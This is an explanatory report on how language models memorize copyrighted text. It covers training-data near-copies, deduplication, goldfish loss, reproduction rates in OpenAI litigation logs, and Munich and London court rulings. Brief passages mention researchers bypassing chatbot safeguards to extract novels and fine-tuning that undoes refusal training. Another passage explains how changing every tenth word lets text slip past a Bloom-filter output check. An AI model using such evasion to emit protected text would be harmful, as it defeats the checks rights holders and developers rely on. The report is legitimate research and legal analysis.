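Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, tested how much such near-copies contribute to memorization. They wrote artificial passages of 100 tokens, added each to a small model's training data along with altered versions, and measured how reliably membership inference could detect the original. They then worked out how many exact copies would have had the same effect.

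A version with 10 of its 100 tokens changed counted for 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, so ten such versions had about the same effect as six exact copies. A version with half its tokens changed still counted for 0.13 to 0.19. Paraphrases counted for 0.13 to 0.34, and those that shared more words with the original counted for more. The models seem to have retained mostly wording rather than meaning, which makes the result especially relevant to copyright. Shilov and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested extraction.

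Their experiments used models of only one to three billion parameters and added the passages after the models' original training. But near-copies are common in real data. Wikipedia articles on French communes, for example, follow a template and differ mainly in the name and a few details. Shilov and colleagues studied 100 passages that each occurred about 1,000 times in SlimPajama, a dataset whose creators had already removed near-identical documents. They estimated that each passage also had about 4,000 near-copies within 14 edits. Removing exact repeats of 50 tokens would still leave each passage with an average of 2,500 near-copies within 20 edits.

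In an earlier paper, *Mosaic Memory* (2024), the same researchers found that almost 30 percent of the repeated passages in the Pile had at least one near-copy with four or fewer tokens changed. Carlini and colleagues counted only exact copies, so some of the memorization they attributed to those copies may have come from near-copies.

### Why deduplication can't remove a famous book

Suppose a fan site, a book review and a school worksheet all quote the same paragraph of *Harry Potter*. A tool that compares whole documents will keep all three, because most of their text is different. A tool that removes repeats of 50 tokens will catch the paragraph if the quotations are long and exact, but it will miss a 30-word quotation or a long one with enough small differences. For example, changing one token in each quarter of a 100-token passage leaves no run of 50 matching tokens.

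Thousands of pages can each quote a different part of a novel and together contain much of it. These quotations would remain even if a developer deleted every copy of the novel, and Phi 4 probably memorized passages of *Harry Potter* from quotations like these. A developer could remove such quotations by deleting shorter repeated passages, but this would also delete common phrases and leave gaps in many documents.

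Deduplication is also designed to keep one copy, so if the developer trains on a complete novel, even perfect deduplication leaves that novel in the data. Deduplication probably works best for a little-known book that appears in a few identical files and that hardly anyone quotes.

### Experiments that control the number of copies

Text that occurs often on the web includes software licenses, advertisements and pages of blank space, which may be easier to memorize for reasons other than repetition. In one test by Carlini and colleagues, many passages with about 140 copies were mostly blank space, which made that group easier to reproduce than passages with more copies.

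Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided this problem by randomizing how often each text appeared. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and inserted book passages, biographies and other texts into the training data 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They left out some texts for comparison, and removed 7,540 documents that already contained text they planned to insert.

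The 8-billion-parameter model memorized more than the smaller one at the same number of copies, and its memorization became measurable with fewer copies. But both sizes memorized less when Wei and colleagues trained them on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, with the same inserted texts, an effect they call dilution. Memorization depended on how often a text appeared relative to the rest of the data, as well as on the number of copies.

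The timing also mattered. A 1-billion-parameter model that received the inserted texts only in the first quarter of training showed no memorization of them in tests after training. A model that received them only in the last quarter memorized more than one that received them throughout. Wei and colleagues suggest placing sensitive text early in training, although they warn that their tests may miss some memorization.

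They also compared popular and unpopular books from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain texts. They expected the models to memorize popular books better, because other documents discuss them more. When the number of copies was equal, the smaller models showed no noticeable difference and the larger ones only a slight one. If the same holds for models like Llama 3.1 70B, fame affects memorization mainly because people copy and quote famous books.

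The number of copies a model needs to memorize a text depends on how memorization is tested. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens predicted Wikipedia passages measurably better after four copies, but a stricter test based on reproducing the text showed a difference only after 16 copies.

### How much can a model hold?

A calculation shows why a large model can't memorize all its training data. Morris and colleagues trained small models on random sequences of tokens. Random text has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by storing information about the particular sequences. Each token was one of 2,048 equally likely possibilities, so it carried 11 bits of information, and a 64-token sequence carried 704 bits.

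As Morris and colleagues added sequences, the amount each model stored rose and then leveled off, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The same figure would give a 70-billion-parameter model such as Llama 3.1 70B a capacity of

70 billion parameters × 3.6 bits = 252 billion bits

or 31.5 gigabytes. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, so the capacity per training token would be

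252 billion bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.017 bits

This is one bit for every 60 tokens. A single bit is only enough to choose between two equally likely words, so the model can't be a complete archive of its training text.

But one book takes up very little of that capacity. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to record any token without using any knowledge of English. *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, at roughly 100,000 tokens, would take 1.7 million bits, or less than a thousandth of one percent of the estimated capacity. The model could hold nearly 150,000 novels of that length if it stored nothing else, but it also needs capacity for grammar, facts and its other abilities.

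The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter may not apply to such a large model. The biggest model in the capacity experiments had about 20 million parameters, so the calculation extrapolates to one 3,500 times larger. It also assumes that capacity for random tokens predicts capacity for books. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of around 2 bits per parameter, based on stored facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only 0.78 bits in a similar experiment with random data and different models.

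At 0.78 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model could hold about 55 billion bits, or 0.004 bits per training token. That would still be enough for more than 30,000 novels the length of *Harry Potter*. Under either estimate, the model can't hold all of its training data, but it has plenty of room for some whole books.

Models also don't spread their capacity evenly, because training tends to favor repeated text. Storing a passage takes about the same number of bits whether it occurs once or 1,000 times in the data, but it improves the model's predictions at every occurrence.

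Consistent with this, Morris and colleagues found that when they trained models on a large enough set of real text with no duplicate sequences, the models completed passages from it no more often than unseen passages. Extraction therefore gave no sign of memorization, although near-copies in the unseen text may have hidden some. A widely quoted novel is different because its passages are repeated across the web.

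A developer can fairly use the capacity argument against the claim that a model contains all its training data, but not against an author who has extracted a particular book from the model.

### Training methods that prevent memorization

Developers can also change how a model learns from the text. Standard training adjusts the weights to make every token in a passage more probable. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) proposed not training the model to predict some of the tokens, typically one in four, while still using them as context for later ones. When the model later continues the passage, it has to guess those tokens, and a wrong guess usually leads it away from the original.

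The researchers call this the goldfish loss. In their example, a model that predicts each memorized token with 99.9 percent probability would reproduce a 256-token passage 77 percent of the time. If training had skipped a third of the tokens and the model guessed each of those correctly with 95 percent probability, it would reproduce the passage only 1 percent of the time.

The method has to skip the same tokens every time a passage appears, because the model would otherwise learn the skipped tokens from other copies. Whether to skip a token therefore depends on a fixed calculation from the 13 tokens before it. When the same 13 tokens appear on another web page, the calculation gives the same result, even if the rest of the page is different.

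In the most extreme test, Hans and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 100 Wikipedia articles for 100 passes. The model memorized 84 of the articles word for word with standard training and none with the goldfish loss. They also trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens that included 2,000 Wikipedia documents, each repeated 50 times. With the goldfish loss, this model reproduced the documents about as well as a model that had never trained on them.

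Other researchers have since tried the goldfish loss on larger models. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) measured copying with a score that reaches 1 for a perfect copy. After 128 exposures to a passage, an 8-billion-parameter model with standard training scored above 0.95 on most passages, while models trained with the goldfish loss stayed below 0.4. The goldfish loss skipped only 2 percent of tokens, and models trained with it did about as well on standard benchmarks as the model with standard training.

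The goldfish loss, which skips some tokens when computing the training loss, can't remove what a model has already memorized. *Democratizing AI* (2025) applied it while further training models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Exact reproduction fell to about the same level as for text left out of that training, but rose slightly as the larger model's training continued. The researchers think the larger model had already memorized the skipped tokens when it first trained on Wikipedia.

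The main drawback is slower learning. Hans and colleagues found that models trained with the goldfish loss were worse at predicting new text at first, but caught up once they had trained on the same number of unskipped tokens. If training skips one token in four, the model needs about a third more text to catch up. Skipping can also keep a model from learning useful facts. For example, if the program chose which tokens to skip based on only the seven preceding tokens, a model might never learn that "the Los Angeles Department of Water and" ends with "Power".

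The method is aimed at verbatim copying, but a model trained with it can still memorize fragments between the skipped tokens, and membership inference works almost as well as it does without the method. Near-copies could also be a problem. If one of the 13 preceding tokens differs, the program may skip a different token, so the model could learn from one version what training skipped in another.

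Differential privacy limits how much any single training example can affect the model. It protects a passage much less when that passage appears in thousands of examples, because their effects add up. It also makes training more expensive and tends to make the model worse. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a newer method, Memorization Sinks, which steers the memorization of each text into its own small set of the network's units. Developers could then remove those units with less damage to the model's general abilities.

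### Why a measurement applies to one version of a model

Llama 3.1 70B has memorized far more of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* than Llama 1 65B, although the two models are almost the same size and Meta trained both on Books3. Meta trained the newer model on far more text, so it should have memorized less of the book if dilution were the only factor. But a larger collection of web pages may contain more quotations from the book, and Meta may have changed how often or how late in training it used the book. The comparison doesn't show which change was responsible.

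Even within one model family, a larger model isn't always more likely to reproduce a particular passage. Cooper and colleagues tested the Llama 1 models on a quotation from *The Great Gatsby*. The 30-billion-parameter version was the most likely to reproduce it, with a probability of 35.2 percent, and the 65-billion-parameter version was less likely.

A measurement therefore applies only to one version of a model, trained on one set of data in one way. If a developer retrains a model after deduplicating its data more thoroughly, the old extraction results may no longer hold. Neither an author nor Meta can rely on a test of one Llama model, such as Llama 3.1 70B, to show whether an earlier or later one memorized her novel.

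## How often do chatbots reproduce training text in ordinary use?

Ahmed and colleagues deliberately extracted long passages of novels from production chatbots, and with two of the four models they first had to get around safeguards. Most people ask a chatbot for a recipe, some code or help with a letter. The study doesn't measure how often these users receive somebody else's text, and that frequency matters mainly for the output claim.

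The largest body of evidence comes from the copyright suits that newspapers and authors brought against OpenAI in New York, where the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with personal details removed. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI told the court on October 23, 2026 that its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions of the publishers' articles in this sample. This count is the defendant's evidence, and the judge had not ruled on it by early November.

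### How rare is 24 in 20 million?

Twenty-four cases in 20 million conversations is a rate of 1.2 per million. The count is so small that, even if the sample is perfectly random, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.8 per million.

At a rate of 1.2 per million, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 reproductions. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it has over a billion weekly users. If each had one conversation a week, ChatGPT would produce about 62,000 reproductions a year. That would mean some every day, though a given user would almost never see one.

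The publishers' own experts found similar or lower rates, at least as OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) reports them:

| Whose expert | Rate | Cases per billion at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.00012% | 1,200 |
| *The New York Times* and the *Daily News* group | 0.00011% | 1,100 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 200 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% | 80 |
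| *The Intercept* | 0.000002% | 20 |

These rates probably have different denominators. The last rate would mean 0.4 of a case in 20 million conversations, so *The Intercept*'s expert must have divided by something larger, perhaps the number of answers. Each expert may also have searched only for their own client's articles, which would lower the rates for small outlets.

### How the count changes with the length of a match

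OpenAI's summary of the search gives no minimum length for a match. It lists the longest verbatim matches as 29 and 43 words but doesn't make clear whose analysis found them. Under the usual 50-token minimum (about 37 words), only the 43-word match would count.

In its brief in the authors' case, OpenAI (2026) reported that its expert had searched the same conversations for text from 212 books and found 14 verbatim or near-verbatim passages. Twelve were 32 words or shorter, and the other two were 67 and 122 words.

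| Shortest match counted | Cases in 20 million conversations | Cases per billion |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the expert accepted | 14 | 700 |
| 37 words | 2 | 100 |
| 100 words | 1 | 50 |

OpenAI adds that none of the 14 passages made up more than 0.017 percent of a book. That percentage is probably wrong, because the 122-word passage would have to come from a book of more than 700,000 words, which is longer than *War and Peace*.

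Counting answers instead of conversations also makes the rate look smaller. The 20 million conversations contain 95 million answers, so the 14 passages come to about one in every 7 million answers.

### Which works, and which conversations?

The publishers assert rights in more than 10.8 million articles, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. A search for all the articles found 24 matches, while a search for 212 books found 14, a rate per title about 30,000 times higher. Books are longer than articles, and OpenAI counted near-verbatim matches only for the books. Many of the articles are also obscure. Two-thirds of the *Times* articles in the suit appeared before 1981, and few people ask a chatbot about those.

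Neither search covered novels by other authors, song lyrics, computer code or the rest of the web. The rate of 1.2 per million therefore covers only these publishers' articles, and the rate for all training text must be at least as high.

Most conversations also have nothing to do with the plaintiffs' works, which keeps the rate low however much the model has memorized. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) cited an estimate by the publishers' expert that 0.001 to 0.006 percent of the conversations would contain relevant outputs. That is 200 to 1,200 conversations, and 24 cases would be 2 to 12 percent of them. This is only a rough illustration, because the expert made the estimate before receiving the sample and "relevant" covers more than verbatim copying. But a publisher could reasonably care more about the share of relevant conversations than about the share of all conversations.

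OpenAI's expert also submitted prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no reproduction in over 68,000 outputs. This is useful evidence of what happens when people do ask about the articles. But if we treat the outputs as independent, the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 44 per million, which is 37 times the rate in the conversation logs.

Deliberate attempts to extract articles produced more copying. OpenAI says experts for three of the publishers used over 250 million prompts and got partial copies of less than 2.6 percent of those publishers' articles. The *Times* alone is suing over about six million articles, so the total could still exceed 100,000.

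### The dispute over the sample

The publishers object that OpenAI spoiled the sample before they could search it. The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs’ Motion for Sanctions* (2026) accuses OpenAI of deleting about 5 percent of the selected conversations and substituting others, then replacing roughly another 5 percent because of what OpenAI called a processing error. OpenAI also used an AI tool that made over 19 billion redactions. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang called the redacted sample unusable, and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January 2026, a week before evidence gathering ended. The publishers asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample at all.

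The substitutions alone probably don't change the result much. To raise the overall rate to 10 per million, the 2 million missing conversations would have to contain about 176 reproductions, a rate more than 60 times that of the rest. The redactions could matter more. If the tool blacked out a name in the middle of a 40-word passage, a search for exact text would find two short fragments and might count neither. The publishers say even the later version hides many of their names and web addresses.

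OpenAI says the authors searched a second, larger sample of 108 million conversations and found 31 cases, or about 0.3 per million. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported in March that Wang had ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million conversations from before it began filtering out protected text. Those and the original 20 million probably make up the 108 million. The authors' rate is lower than the 0.7 per million that OpenAI's own expert found for books, even though one would expect more copying without a filter. The two sides may have counted differently, so the comparison is weak evidence about the filter.

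In Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026), the plaintiffs still maintain that the models reproduce their material for end users. The models in their suit are all old, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, so none of these rates describes the current ChatGPT.

### Did the text come from the weights or from the web?

ChatGPT can also search the web. When a user asks what time a museum opens, for example, OpenAI's Browse feature turns the question into a search query, gets results from a search engine and may fetch some of the pages. It picks out relevant excerpts, which the model uses to write an answer.

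A chatbot can repeat a sentence from an article it fetched without having memorized it, just as it can repeat text a user pastes into the chat. Such copying is not evidence against the content claim. It can still contradict the output claim, because the user receives the newspaper's sentence whether the model memorized it or fetched it.

OpenAI accuses the publishers of mixing up training and browsing, but its summary of the 24 matches doesn't separate the two either. If some of the matches came from fetched pages, the rate for memorized text is below 1.2 per million. If the expert excluded conversations that used Browse, the figure understates how much copied text users received. The publishers argue that the substitutions left too few Browse conversations in the sample, and the 88 million older conversations contain none.

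Investigators can often tell where a passage came from by checking the log for a web search or repeating the prompt with search turned off. Text from an article published after the model's training ended must have come from the web or the user.

The distinction may also matter legally. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, argues in a filing that training the models was likely fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely is not (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). OpenAI replies to the publishers that Browse extracts facts, and that the model limits how many words from any one source can appear in an answer.

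### Experiments with ordinary prompts

Working outside the lawsuits, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) compared chatbots' answers with text from the web in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*. They gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta 3,696 prompts of the kind people really write, such as requests for a travel blog post, a movie review or a tutorial. They then searched 10 terabytes of web text for exact matches of at least 50 characters, or about eight words, excluding anything the model could have copied from the prompt.

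On average, 7 to 15 percent of each model's text fell inside such a match. The rates were similar in about 73,000 real conversations with older models. But a match of eight words is too short to show memorization. One match was "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which anybody might write.

Longer matches were much rarer. About 2.5 percent of the answers contained a match of 100 characters (some 17 words), and about 0.01 percent contained one of 1,000 characters (some 170 words). The second rate equals 100 per million, far above OpenAI's 1.2, even though the matches are longer than any in the newspaper case. It is probably higher mainly because Aerni and colleagues searched for text from anywhere on the web and used prompts that asked for whole pieces of writing.

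Overlap varied widely by type of writing. Encyclopedia articles averaged more than 27 percent, while half of the short stories written for one online forum's prompts had none. Among the longest matches from each model, six of nine contained computer code. Another was a 1,170-character stretch of Wikipedia's article on black holes. Wikipedia lets anyone reuse its text under a license, and some of the code was boilerplate, so these matches don't measure how often infringement occurs.

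Two comparisons suggest that memorization explains part of the overlap. The models' text overlapped with the web almost twice as much when they wrote about news events from before their training ended as when they wrote about later ones. Their text also generally overlapped more than text people wrote for the same tasks. The exception was movie reviews, where the human text averaged over 7 percent overlap because some people had plagiarized. Of the 135 human reviews that overlapped by at least 80 percent, 101 were copies of older reviews on the same site.

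Telling the models not to reproduce existing text reduced the overlap on average, from around 16 percent to around 6 percent for Meta's Llama 3.1 models. Some answers still contained matches of 600 to 700 characters, so users can't rely on such an instruction to get original text.

### How output filters work

Companies also check answers for protected text before users see them. OpenAI can't compare every answer with trillions of words of training data while a user waits, so it uses a Bloom filter, a compact way of checking whether something is on a list. In general, such a filter works like this:

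1. The developer starts with a long row of zeros.
2. It runs each listed word sequence through several formulas. Each formula gives a position in the row, and the developer changes the zero there to a one.
3. As the model writes, the program runs each new sequence through the same formulas and looks up those positions.
4. If any position holds a zero, the sequence is not on the list. If all of them hold ones, it probably is, and the program can stop the answer.

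The filter catches every sequence on its list and occasionally flags one that isn't. But changing "Mum" to "Mom" makes the formulas give different positions, so the filter treats the altered sequence as new text. If a filter lists ten-word sequences, a model could change every tenth word of a chapter and output the other 90 percent without triggering it.

A developer can catch some of these near-copies by ignoring capitals and punctuation, or by listing shorter sequences. But shorter sequences also block common phrases and legitimate quotations. Measuring how similar two passages are would catch more, but it takes far more computation than a lookup. OpenAI's filter is further limited because it covers only a subset of the training text.

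Aerni and colleagues observed output filters in 2024. Google's Gemini sometimes returned an error marked as recitation, and OpenAI's models occasionally stopped mid-sentence, but the filters still let through long matches with existing text.

OpenAI also trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text. This training changes the weights but doesn't necessarily erase what a model has memorized, as Rando and Tramèr showed by fine-tuning ChatGPT.

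A filter doesn't change a model's weights, so a low rate of reproduction in the conversation logs doesn't show that the model has memorized little. OpenAI built its list by testing internally for the sequences its models were most prone to reproduce, so the list is evidence of what those models had memorized.

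## Is a model that has memorized a work a copy of that work?

Filters that block a model from outputting memorized text don't remove that text from its weights. If the weights are legally a copy of a novel, OpenAI may have infringed the author's copyright just by making them, even if no user ever sees a sentence of the novel. If they aren't, the author can sue only over the copy used for training and over what users receive.

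In November 2025, a judge in London found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, but a week later a court in Munich found that OpenAI's models contained copies of German song lyrics. American courts haven't decided the question. Some American plaintiffs have argued that a model is a derivative work (an adaptation, like a translation or a film version) of everything in its training data. Judges have mostly rejected this, because a derivative work has to be substantially similar to the original's protected expression.

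### Applying the American definition to weights

Under the Copyright Act, a copy is a material object in which a work is fixed. A hard drive that holds Llama 3.1 70B is a material object, and the weights on it stay the same until somebody changes them. It doesn't matter that nobody can read a novel directly from the weights, because nobody can read one directly from the magnetic pattern on a hard drive either. It is difficult to decide whether the drive holds the novel or only a model that can generate it.

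Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that the drive holds whatever the model has memorized. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The model outputs a long passage that matches a specific work in its training data.
2. The prompt did not contain the passage, and chance can't explain the match.
3. The sampling procedure only picks among the model's predictions, and knows nothing about the work.
4. The passage must therefore be encoded in the weights, where training put it.
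5. Since someone can reproduce the passage from the weights with a machine, the weights are a copy of it.

"The Files Are in the Computer" rejects the comparison between a model and a video recorder. A video recorder copies any program equally well, while a model is much better at producing some texts than others, and its training determines which. The paper takes no position on whether copies memorized in a model infringe.

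Cooper has since qualified the fifth step. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) accept that memorized text is in the weights but doubt that American courts will always call the model a copy. Mark Lemley is a Stanford law professor who has represented the defendants in several AI copyright suits, including *Kadrey v. Meta*, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

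Lemley and Cooper defend the fourth step against *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, which compares extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan of someone looking at it. The scan may contain information about the picture, but a separate system has to turn that information into an image. They reply that extraction involves no such system, because the model being tested generates the text itself.

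The wording of the Copyright Act doesn't settle the fifth step. Under the Act, a work is "fixed" when someone embodies it in a copy "by or under the authority of the author". Read literally, this means a pirated book isn't a copy and so can't infringe. Courts have always ignored the problem. Lemley and Cooper conclude that judges can't rely on the definition's plain meaning and will have to consider its purpose and earlier cases.

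### What the earlier cases covered

Most earlier cases concerned files that give the same result every time. A compressed photograph may have lost some detail, but it opens as the same picture every time. A model's weights don't change between runs either, but with random sampling the same prompt may produce a memorized passage only some of the time.

The nearest precedents involve a garden and video games. In *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), the Seventh Circuit held that a garden was too changeable to count as fixed. Lemley and Cooper think the court went too far, since a gardener can largely reproduce a garden from a plan. Courts have held, however, that a video game's display is fixed because many of its sights and sounds recur, even though no two players see exactly the same sequence of images.

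In *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), the Ninth Circuit held that files describing new levels for a game infringed the game's copyright because they made the software build new scenes from the original images. But those images were already stored in the game, so the case doesn't show that a program contains every scene it might generate.

At the other extreme, Microsoft Word can produce any novel in English, but only if somebody types it in, so nobody would say that Word contains *Harry Potter*. Lemley and Cooper place language models between Word and the video game. They predict that courts will take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract.

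### A book that comes out at once, one that takes 1,000 tries and one that never comes out

*Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* is the easy case because Llama 3.1 70B produces nearly the whole book from a few opening characters, and the same settings give the same text every time. Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably find a copy, because the model stores something very close to a set of instructions for producing the book. They put the extraction probability at over 95 percent throughout the text, which conflicts with the books study, where passages with a probability of at least 50 percent covered only 43 percent of the novel. Their argument doesn't depend on the higher figure, since beam search produced the book.

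Suppose a model gives the real continuation of a passage once in 1,000 tries and a different one each other time. Nobody thinks the other 999 continuations were already stored in the model. If every text a model could generate were stored in it, a model that fits on one computer would hold more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. Lemley and Cooper suggest that a court may treat the real continuation the same way, as text the model generated on the spot. They compare this to having the ingredients of the book but not the book itself.

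They also acknowledge a counterargument. If the memorized continuation had a probability of 0.1 percent and each of the others had a probability of 0.000001 percent, it would be 100,000 times as likely as any of them. That is hard to explain unless the model has retained something specific to the book. They still think there is probably no copy in the legal sense if extraction takes thousands of attempts.

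The 1,000 tries are also for a single 50-token passage. A novel of 100,000 tokens contains 2,000 such passages, so extracting all of it this way would take about two million tries, which does not seem straightforward.

But beam search can often recover such a passage in one attempt. Lemley and Cooper accept this, and say that the legal answer will depend on the state of extraction research. This makes their rule awkward, because a model could become a copy of a novel when somebody publishes a new search algorithm, even though the model's weights have not changed.

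The third book is Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. When Lemley and Cooper gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few sentences, it continued with a different story. That story included the name of the book's hero, James Stark, which wasn't in the prompt, so the model had learned something about the book. But it reproduced none of Kadrey's text beyond the prompt. Lemley and Cooper conclude that, as far as current methods can show, the model contains no copy of the book in any meaningful legal sense.

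Many books fall between these examples because the model can reproduce only parts of them. The rule can apply to those parts, since copying a small portion of a work can infringe if the portion contains more than a trivial amount of protected expression. A model that readily reproduces two chapters of a novel could be a copy of those chapters, but reproducing only the copyright notice wouldn't be enough.

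The rule does not define "straightforward." Ahmed and colleagues got most of *Harry Potter* from Gemini 2.5 Pro by asking it to continue the text, but had to bypass safeguards to get it from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A judge who considers only the weights might ignore the safeguards, while one who considers the whole product might find the book straightforward to extract from Gemini but not from Claude.

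The rule also separates the question of what a model contains from the question of whether it is legally a copy. In the case that takes 1,000 tries, the model has memorized the passage, so a developer can't truthfully say that the model holds only general statistics, but might still persuade a court that there is no copy.

### Lemley and Cooper's objections to their own rule

Lemley and Cooper offer the rule as a prediction, but they don't like it. They would prefer a legal test based on whether a model generates infringing output, rather than on whether its weights contain copies that nobody may ever see. They consider three ways to reach that result.

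Congress could delete the word "reproduced" from the phrase "perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated". Lemley and Cooper say this would limit copyright to copies that reach people. But the deletion may not be enough, because the definition would still cover an object from which a work *can* be perceived with the aid of a machine. Llama 3.1 70B seems to meet that description for *Harry Potter*. Lemley and Cooper also worry that lobbyists would use the opportunity to make the Copyright Act worse.

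Courts could instead extend the streaming cases, in which judges held that a buffer holding a few seconds of video is too short-lived to be a copy. They would reason that an intermediate version nobody can watch or read shouldn't count. But those rulings depended on how briefly the buffer held the video, and a model's weights can last for years.

The third option is to call the copy *de minimis*, meaning too trivial to matter. When a pinball machine appeared in the background of a film, a court excused the use because viewers would hardly notice its artwork. A judge might similarly excuse a passage that users can't realistically get out of a chatbot. This would stretch the doctrine, and Lemley and Cooper cite research showing that the defense usually fails. The defense would also do little to help the maker of an open-weight model that reproduces a whole novel.

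### Munich: song lyrics in ChatGPT

GEMA, a German society that manages music rights, sued two OpenAI companies over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics and that the chatbot reproduced large parts of them verbatim when given simple queries. OpenAI relied on the content claim, telling the court that its models learn general patterns and do not store specific pieces of training data, according to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*.

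The Munich Regional Court ruled mostly for GEMA on November 11, 2025. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, explains that the judges found two reproductions, one in the model and one when the chatbot gave a user the lyrics. According to a passage quoted in Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the probabilities of the tokens in the memorized text were "often close to 100%". Lyrics with probabilities this high are easy to extract, so they would very probably count as copies under Lemley and Cooper's rule too.

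OpenAI also invoked the European exception for text and data mining, which permits some copying for automated analysis. The court accepted that the exception covered the copies OpenAI made to prepare its training data, but not the lyrics that remained in the model, because keeping them served no further analysis. OpenAI could therefore copy the lyrics for a lawful purpose and still infringe by producing a model that retained them.

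The judges granted an injunction, damages and an order for information. They dismissed a separate claim that the chatbot had violated the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

The same court applied this reasoning to music on July 31, 2026, in GEMA's suit against Suno, an American company with an AI music generator. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that the case concerned six well-known works, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Suno did not dispute that it had trained on them, and its generator output them in response to relatively simple prompts. The court again held that the memorized works were reproductions within the model and that the mining exception did not cover them.

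### London: photographs in Stable Diffusion

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI over the training of Stable Diffusion. During the trial it dropped its claim about the training itself because, as Tobitt (2025) reports, it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. That left a claim of secondary infringement, which concerns dealing in infringing copies that someone has already made. The European Audiovisual Observatory lists what Getty had to prove:

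1. Stability had imported the model into the UK, or had possessed, sold or hired it out there, or offered it for sale or hire.
2. The model was an "article" and an "infringing copy".
3. Stability knew, or had reason to believe, that it was an infringing copy.

On the second point, Getty made the unusual argument that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because making its weights would have infringed copyright if Stability had done it in the UK. Getty did not say that the model stored any of its photographs, according to the law firm William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, and under this argument the model didn't need to contain any.

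Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the claim on November 4, 2025. She accepted that a model could in principle be an article, but held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy and did not store one. She described them as "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training.

Her finding concerned only Getty's works, which Getty hadn't alleged the model stored, so it isn't a general endorsement of the content claim. It would be wrong if applied to everything in Stable Diffusion, since researchers had already extracted near-copies of some training images.

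Getty did win a narrow trademark claim because some images generated by Stable Diffusion carried its watermarks. The model presumably learned the watermarks because they appear on so many of Getty's pictures, so their presence in its output isn't evidence that it memorized any particular photograph.

### Why the two courts disagreed

Most of the difference comes from the evidence and how the parties argued. GEMA showed the Munich judges lyrics that the model had produced in response to simple requests. Getty gave the London judge no reason to find that its photographs were in the model. If Getty had shown that Stable Diffusion could reproduce a particular photograph, Smith's reasoning would apparently have allowed her to find that the model contained a copy of it.

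The statutes also mattered, mainly by shaping what each side had to prove. GEMA could rely on the European reproduction right, which covers copying "by any means and in any form", in whole or in part. Getty had lost its direct claim for lack of evidence about where the training took place, so it had to show that a provision on trade in infringing copies covered the model.

The difference between words and pictures probably matters less, because image generators can memorize photographs too. Memorization is more likely and easier to prove with song lyrics, because they are short, many websites repeat them, and a court can compare them word by word.

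The IPKat guest post *Lost in (incidental) memorization* suggests that courts are treating the technical form of the information as decisive, and proposes that a copy exists only if people can perceive it through normal use of the medium. Under that test, the lyrics in the Munich case would still be copies, since users only had to ask for them. Llama's *Harry Potter* would be harder to classify, because Cooper and colleagues used a special program to get the whole book.

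### The appeals and the EU Court of Justice

Neither judgment is final. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026), and Lemley and Cooper describe the appeal as still pending. In London, Smith gave Getty permission to appeal the same month. In the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, she called the meaning of "infringing copy" a pure question of law on which reasonable lawyers may differ. The Court of Appeal does not appear to have ruled yet.

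A win for Getty on appeal would make memorization largely irrelevant to this kind of claim, because Getty argues that a model can be an infringing copy without containing a copy of the work. A win therefore wouldn't show that Stable Diffusion contains Getty's photographs. A developer that trained a model abroad could be liable for bringing it into the UK even if the model had memorized nothing.

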